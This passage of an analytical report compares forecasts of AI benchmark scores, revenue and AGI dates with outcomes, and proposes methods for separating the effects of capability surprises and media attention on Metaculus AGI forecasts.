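Participants overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Their low AI forecasts therefore don't reflect a general habit of expecting too little change.

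### A survey that came close

Forecasts for 2025 were much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the end of 2024. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project scored the answers together. Many of the 421 respondents followed AI Digest on social media or read its newsletter. The last column shows the share of respondents whose 80% range contained the outcome, among the 111 to 149 who gave a valid range.

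| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
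| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome about 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the intended rate. (Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the figure for that row may be slightly off.) The respondents did worse on revenue, partly because AI Digest had shown them an old starting figure. But even if they had started from the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, the more optimistic respondents, who expected revenue to triple, would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

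These respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 2042. The respondents' forecasts show that some people judged the pace of AI progress in 2025 well, but most forecasters probably expected less.

### Todd's comparison of October 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Many of his cases come from LEAP, a panel he joined in August 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September of that year.

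Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 94% is not strictly comparable with his forecast, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. But AI had passed 32% on the old version a year before his deadline.

Other panelists made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, possibly because the benchmark's problems change over time. Both figures are far above the 2026 forecast.

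In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. These forecasts are weaker evidence of misjudgment, because the panelists may have had a reasonable view of the pace but an old starting point. Todd says AI had reached three hours by April, so the forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The experts' median was 2.3 times the Forecasting Research Institute's starting figure of 1.5 hours, and the same growth from three hours would have given almost seven hours. Todd predicted six, which he thinks is on track.

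The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate it fully. Assuming the chance was the same every year, the median forecast implied only about a 4% chance of a solution that soon. Todd had given it 7% by the end of 2027. But this was one of many milestones in the survey, and the most surprising one makes forecasters look worse than a typical one would.

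Todd's comparison also came too early to catch every forecast that was too high. A record score can only rise, so we may learn that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low before the year ends, but we can't know that it was too high until then. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies could still be too high. The early timing doesn't explain the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro results, which had passed the 2026 forecasts by the end of 2025.

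Todd suggests that what company leaders predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months. That is one to three times as long as they said, compared with 1.3 to 2 times for the self-driving claims that came true. Todd's rule summarises many loose public statements about the near future, so it would be risky to apply it to a forecast for 2035.

### How many surprises there were

The superforecasters' results in the tournament look terrible if the four AI questions are treated as independent. They gave the outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, which would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. The AI experts' probabilities would put it at 1 in 500.

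But all four outcomes depended on language models getting better at reasoning. If one advance was enough to cause them all, the chance of all four could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, or 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The superforecasters still did worse, but their results no longer look like proof that they misunderstood AI.

The same caution applies to the rest of the evidence. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together. If forecasters' errors on ten benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent errors. The low forecasts since 2021 may therefore reflect about three surprises: Minerva in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023, and the progress of reasoning models since late 2024.

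### Whether revisions predicted the errors

In a regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions, the constant term captures consistent error in one direction, and the slope captures underreaction. A forecaster who is always ten points too low is biased, but her slope is zero. If a forecaster instead underreacts equally to good and bad news, her slope is positive even though her errors average zero.

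In August 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted a score of 21% on the MATH benchmark for June 2023. Their median had risen to 64.1% by July 2022, after Minerva's release, according to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the result was 69.6%.

revision = 64.1 − 21 = 43.1 points

error = 69.6 − 64.1 = 5.5 points

error ÷ revision = 0.13

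Under the partial-adjustment model, a slope of 0.13 would mean that forecasters closed 89% of the gap at once. But much of this revision required no judgment, because Minerva had already scored 50.3% and anyone who looked at the record had to add at least 29.3 points. The forecasters chose only the other 13.8 points, and the error is 0.4 times that amount.

The forecasters seem to have underreacted more on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, and the result was 86.4%, 13.9 points higher. Their 2021 forecast for June 2023 should have been at least the 57.1% they had forecast for June 2022, because the record score can't fall. Any upward revision was therefore at most 15.4 points, so the ratio of error to revision is at least 0.9. Steinhardt had said publicly that 72.5% looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about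 74%, and the forecasters had another month to respond.

Metaculus users instead overestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. They predicted a state-of-the-art score of 74% in July 2022, and their median later rose to 76.3%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The result was 69.6%, so the later forecast was less accurate.

The AI Digest survey contains a similar case. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the final score before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it afterward. The median therefore rose by about 40% of the final score when 30% would have been right, which gives a ratio of −0.25. The two medians may come from different respondents, and the news was misleading, since o3 scored about 25% in OpenAI's tests but about 19% in Epoch's. Still, the same news helped bring forward the Metaculus median for general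 AI in early 2025, so this is some evidence that forecasters overreacted then.

Two of these ratios are positive and two are negative. Four ratios are too few to estimate a slope, especially since the people in each crowd may have changed between forecasts. The resolved questions show that many people expected too little progress, but not that forecasters consistently revise too little.

### Test scores and real research work

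A forecaster can be wrong about test scores but right about how useful AI will be. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argued that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

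Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). Part of the gap is because METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam also says that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real-world task length more than a hundredfold. But the scenario's forecasts used a scale like METR's, and he acknowledges that its creators expected a gap between that scale and real work. The hundredfold difference therefore reflects both forecasting error and a difference in what the two figures measure. Todd reports that AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as in the scenario on a broader set of indicators.

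The growth of the gap between benchmarks and real work matters more than its size. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap delays AI by only about 20 months. But if task length grows more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, the delay keeps getting longer. Naam finds that it grew much more slowly in real work at OpenAI between June and October 2026. The finding covers one company over a few months, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. It is still a serious reason to doubt that a benchmark trend will lead to AGI on schedule.

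Revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than forecast. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. Customers are evidently finding AI more useful than forecasters expected, though they could be paying for many short tasks. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

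### How much this says about AGI dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends identifying which kinds of forecaster best predict near-term AI progress, to help decide whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. Metaculus users do well by that standard: Steinhardt ranked them level with himself and ahead of the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. Metaculus has also reviewed its own resolved AI questions and found that its forecasts beat simple baselines. Metaculus users, who produce the best-known AGI median, therefore have a better record than most of the groups that underestimated benchmark progress, so those groups' errors are weak evidence that Metaculus's AGI dates were too late.

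So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has shown little relation to their long-range views. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast the research benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected this later. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

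Forecasters can make the same prediction about a benchmark but disagree about what it measures. Suppose two forecasters both expected AI to reach 90% on FrontierMath in 2030 and AGI to follow in 2040, but AI reached 90% in 2026. If the first thinks AGI will come ten years after that score, she should move her AGI date to 2036. If the second thinks AGI depends on something FrontierMath doesn't test, such as learning on the job, he has little reason to move his. Both made the same error about the benchmark, so an analyst can't tell from that error alone how far either AGI date should move.

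The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which will be a more direct test when it resolves. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, although Hadshar shows that only five AI experts answered. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

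## Whether media attention or capability gains moved the forecasts

AI beat most forecasters' expectations after 2021, which was a good reason to bring AGI dates forward. But the models that beat expectations also made headlines, and forecasters may have been responding to the headlines. An analyst could try to separate the two influences with a regression:

r_t = α + β₀S_t + β₁S_{t−1} + γ₀A_t + γ₁A_{t−1} + e_t

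Here r_t is the number of months by which a forecast date for AGI moved earlier in quarter t. S_t is the capability surprise, or how far AI's results that quarter exceeded forecasters' expectations, and A_t is the change in media attention. S_{t−1} and A_{t−1} are the same quantities one quarter earlier. The β and γ coefficients convert these four quantities into months, α is the average movement when all four are zero, and e_t is the movement the other terms don't explain. Distant dates can move earlier by more months than near ones, so percentage changes in the expected wait would be a fairer measure than months.

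Nobody appears to have published a regression of AGI forecasts on media attention and capability gains. The closest studies look at how bond yields and Metaculus forecasts moved around model releases.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Surprise now (β₀) | Surprise last quarter (β₁) | Attention now (γ₀) | Attention last quarter (γ₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rational updating | Positive | Zero | Zero | Zero |
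| Underreaction to capability news | Positive but too small | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| Overreaction to capability news | Positive but too large | Negative | Zero | Zero |
| Learning about real results from the press | Positive | Zero or positive | Positive | Zero |
| Hype that wears off while coverage stays high | Positive or zero | Zero | Positive | Negative |
| Hype that lasts as long as the coverage | Positive or zero | Zero | Positive | Zero |

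Forecasters who copy last quarter's consensus would produce much the same coefficients as forecasters who underreact, so this regression can't detect herding.

Suppose coverage of AI doubles and stays doubled, and the forecast date moves six months earlier. If the excitement wears off in the next quarter and the date returns to where it was, γ₁ is negative and cancels out γ₀. But if the date stays early for as long as coverage stays high, it returns only when coverage falls. A_t is then negative, so a positive γ₀ accounts for both the overshoot and the reversal, and an analyst who looks only for a negative γ₁ would miss this kind of hype.

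A positive γ₀ doesn't prove hype either. Someone who had ignored AI for a year might read an article about GPT-4, try the model and sensibly move her AGI forecast earlier. The evidence justifies her revision, so she has no reason to reverse it when coverage fades. The analyst should therefore estimate separate coefficients for rises and falls in attention. If dates move earlier when coverage rises and don't move back when it falls, the press was probably informing people rather than exciting them.

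### Surprise rather than raw progress

A forecaster who expects AI to improve should change her AGI date only if AI improves faster or slower than she expected. The two-trend forecaster from Section 3 is an example, with expected and measured growth both in ECI points a year.

| Period | Growth she expected | Measured growth | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 11.5 | 9.7 | −1.8 |
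| July–December 2025 | 10.6 | 15.1 | +4.5 |
| January–June 2026 | 12.4 | 14.8 | +2.4 |

The best score rose in all three periods, but in early 2025 it rose more slowly than the forecaster expected. Growth was almost the same in the next two periods, but she was about half as surprised in 2026 because she had come to expect faster progress.

Surveys can supply the expectations, as the AI Digest survey did for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that some respondents underestimated the Cybench result partly because they hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, so it would have surprised a more careful forecaster less. The regression needs quarterly expectations from the same people whose AGI dates it explains.

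Measuring capability surprises badly would make media attention look important even if attention had no effect. Suppose a typical surprise brings forecast dates forward by 12 months, attention has no effect, and the correlation between attention and the true surprise is 0.7. If half the variance in the analyst's measure of surprise is error, the regression would estimate an effect of only about 4 months for a surprise of that size and 5.6 months for a typical change in attention, even with unlimited data. This happens because attention contains information about the true surprise that the faulty measure misses.

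### Measures of capability

The ECI covers many benchmarks, but its scores change between editions, so an analyst would need the edition available when each forecast was made.

This problem is worse for METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled humans on more than a hundred software tasks, runs an AI agent six times on each, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, so every horizon for a model from 2022 or 2023 is backdated. Forecasters who revised their AGI dates soon after GPT-4 came out could not have been reacting to its time horizon.

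METR has also since rescored older models on a larger suite of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. An analyst should use the scores that were public at the time, dated to when METR published them. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, but METR didn't add its score until 3 February 2026, so in quarterly data the score belongs to the quarter after the release.

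METR's time-horizon estimates are also noisy. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human task times could reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by about 35% in a quarter, so a 30% reduction would erase slightly more than a normal quarter's progress. A constant percentage error wouldn't affect measured quarterly growth, but this one probably grows as models approach the limits of the task suite, so it could be mistaken for a capability surprise.

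METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It added this warning in May 2026 with the score for Claude Mythos Preview, so it mainly affects extending the regression into 2026. The ECI could be used there instead. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This also means the two measures mostly contain the same information, so using both would add little.

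Neither measure matches what Metaculus users are forecasting. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. It estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The harder Metaculus question requires a system that can assemble a model car. A big surprise in software might therefore justify only a small revision to that forecast, so a low β₀ wouldn't prove underreaction.

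### Measures of attention

Google Trends shows how often people search for a term, relative to the busiest point in the chosen period, which it sets to 100. A later surge therefore lowers every earlier value. Searches for "AGI" can also rise in tax season without any news about AI, because the abbreviation also stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on American tax returns.

News counts depend on which outlets a database includes, and an agency story reprinted in fifty newspapers may count as fifty articles. Simple counts also don't distinguish optimistic coverage from pessimistic coverage. According to 80,000 Hours, one story in the media was that GPT-5 had been a massive failure and AI progress had more or less stopped. This coverage would be counted the same way as the excitement over GPT-4, although it should push forecast dates in the opposite direction. An analyst could have readers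 classify articles as optimistic or pessimistic about AI progress and count the two separately.

Wikipedia publishes daily page views for each article, and these counts are not rescaled as Google Trends data are. But people increasingly ask chatbots instead of reading Wikipedia, so page views could fall while interest in AI rises.

All three sources measure the general public's attention, while many forecasters follow research papers and specialist blogs. The number of people joining a Metaculus question is a better measure for the regression. The Metaculus question on general AI gained about ten forecasters a week between February and August 2025, but only about five a week in the twelve weeks after GPT-5's release. By this measure, interest was lower after the release than in the months before it. The disadvantage of this measure is that new forecasters also change the median directly.

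### Why 22 quarters are not enough

Model releases cause both capability surprises and press coverage, so the two tend to rise together. If their correlation is 0.8, 22 quarters of data are about as informative about each one's effect on the forecasts as 8 quarters would be if the two were uncorrelated.

Forecasts can also cause media coverage. The Decoder reported on the falling Metaculus medians, and the AI 2027 scenario itself became news. A positive γ₀ could therefore mean that earlier forecast dates attract coverage. Using only the previous quarter's attention would reduce this problem, but not if journalists and forecasters are both anticipating the same release.

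Quarterly data from mid-2020 to the end of 2025 give about 22 observations. If the regression includes only capability surprise (S_t) and attention (A_t), the partial correlation between attention and revisions, which controls for capability surprise, must exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true partial correlation were 0.58, the test would fail to detect it about one time in five.

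Adding one lag of each variable raises the threshold to 0.47. A reversal may take longer than one lag to appear, since Angeletos and colleagues found that economic forecasters' errors changed sign only after four to eight quarters. Using four lags of each variable raises the threshold to 0.67 and leaves only seven degrees of freedom. The regression is therefore weakest at detecting the delayed reversal that would distinguish hype from the other explanations. Monthly data would add observations but no major releases.

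### Bond yields and Metaculus forecasts around releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They mainly studied how US government bond yields moved, but they also recorded how the Metaculus median forecast for general AI changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after.

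The Metaculus median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. If releases made no difference, a split at least this favourable to earlier dates would occur about 29% of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* states that prediction markets often shift quickly to shorter timelines after major releases, but if publicity about new models reliably pulled dates earlier, the Metaculus split should have been much more lopsided.

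The 30 cases overlap heavily, though. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, and their windows add up to 496 trading days in a year of about 250, so one change in the median can count several times. Forecast timelines also lengthened during most of 2025, for reasons that may have had little to do with any one release.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the work to 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The open models were usually further behind the best available model than the closed ones, yet the Metaculus median moved similarly around both kinds of release. This is some evidence against the view that each release moves forecasts according to how much it advances capability. But open and closed models often came out within weeks of each other, so the same change in the median appears in both groups.

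Bond yields could show whether investors reacted to the same news as forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when the Metaculus date moved earlier. Across all 30 releases, changes in 20-year Treasury yields and in the Metaculus date had a rank correlation of 0.59, but this fell to 0.17 when yield changes were measured using 30 trading days on either side of each release. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that coincided with earlier AGI dates and those that coincided with later ones. Even a robust correlation wouldn't rule out hype, since the same enthusiasm could affect both investors and forecasters.

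Andrews and Farboodi checked whether other news explained the yields, using a stock-market volatility index, a measure of economic surprises and a daily index of news sentiment. The sentiment index measures the tone of economic reporting, not the amount of AI coverage, so it can't substitute for A_t.

### Releases with different mixes of publicity and progress

The table compares the general AI median around several events. The MMLU figures compare the best score on that set of exams with the score Hypermind's forecasters had expected about a year earlier.

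| Event | Evidence of capability | Publicity | Metaculus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases of spring 2022 | MMLU 11 points above forecast | Mostly among specialists | 17 years earlier by October 2022 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Modest advance on existing models | Very large | 8–9 years earlier by mid-2023, together with GPT-4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | MMLU 14 points above forecast | Very large | Included in the row above |
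| o3, announced December 2024 | FrontierMath record rose from about 2% to about 25% in OpenAI's tests | Large within the AI industry | 15 months earlier by late February 2025 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | None | Large for a forecast | 27 months later between February and August |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | ECI on trend | Large, much of it negative | 11 months later between August and October |

The most useful comparison is between spring 2022 and the period of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The surprises on MMLU were similar in size, but the general public heard far more about ChatGPT and GPT-4. The expected wait roughly halved both times, whereas it should have shrunk by a larger proportion in the later period if publicity were the main influence. This suggests that capability news mattered more, although MMLU is only one benchmark and the spring 2022 releases caused plenty of excitement among Metaculus users.

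Another Metaculus question, on whether AI with human-level intelligence will exist before 2040, supports this reading. Because it concerns a fixed year, it avoids the quirks of median dates. Andrews and Farboodi report that its probability climbed steeply and almost continuously from January to June 2022, then rose again after ChatGPT. The first climb began before PaLM and Gato came out. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, might have caused the change around then. This technique could improve results without a new model or a product launch. By autumn 2023 the probability was consistently above 95%, so it had little room to respond to later news.

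ChatGPT's release brought publicity but little new capability, because developers could already use similar models. It was still real evidence for people who had never tried one. The record has no general AI medians between October 2022 and ten days after GPT-4's release, so it can't show how much of the fall ChatGPT alone caused.

OpenAI announced and released o3 in different quarters, which would complicate a quarterly regression. It announced the model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved earlier in the two months after the announcement. METR published its estimate of o3's time horizon, about 110 minutes, on the day of release. An analyst who dated the capability gain to April would wrongly conclude that forecasters had moved before the news arrived.

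AI 2027 is the clearest case of media attention without a capability gain. 80,000 Hours thinks the massive coverage changed the mood, and its own video about the scenario was among the most popular material. But the Metaculus median was more than two years later in August than in February. The coverage may have brought forecast dates forward briefly in April and May, which the February and August readings wouldn't show, but any such effect evidently didn't last.

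The two capability measures differ slightly on GPT-5. 80,000 Hours notes that its ECI score was right on the recent faster trend. METR estimated its time horizon at about 137 minutes, compared with about 160 if the horizon had doubled every seven months from o3. METR says small gaps between models mean little, so GPT-5 was at most a mild disappointment relative to that trend, though a larger one for people who had expected progress to speed up. Most of the year's lengthening in timelines also came before GPT-5's release. Björkegren notes that information about how much it improved on earlier models had been trickling out for months, so forecasters could have reacted to that information before the critical headlines appeared.

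### Better ways to separate the two

Unrelated news can change how much attention a model gets without changing its capability. A model released during an election or at the start of a war will get less coverage than it would have in a quiet week. If similar capability surprises move forecasts less in busy weeks, media attention affects forecasts. However, companies choose their release dates and may save their best models for quiet weeks.

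When METR publishes a score weeks after a model's release, new evidence about capability arrives after most of the publicity has passed. The score for GPT-5.2, for instance, came 55 days after the model's release. An analyst could check whether Metaculus forecasts moved in the days after such scores appeared, and whether they moved in the direction the surprise implied.

Andrews and Farboodi's statistical method would suit either design. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and compared movements around those dates with movements around the releases. The same could be done for forecasts with the daily Metaculus series. Because the comparison comes from the actual series, the method works with few events, but they must be spaced further apart than the 2025 releases were.

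An experiment would give the clearest answer. A forecasting site could show a new benchmark result to a random half of its users and a selection of press coverage to a separately drawn random half, so that a quarter saw both and a quarter saw neither. Random assignment would remove the link between capability gains and media attention. With about 500 users, the site would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect a quarter as large as the normal spread of revisions. It could ask everyone for a new forecast a few months later. If the press coverage had created hype, the people who saw it would have moved their dates earlier at first and then moved them back.
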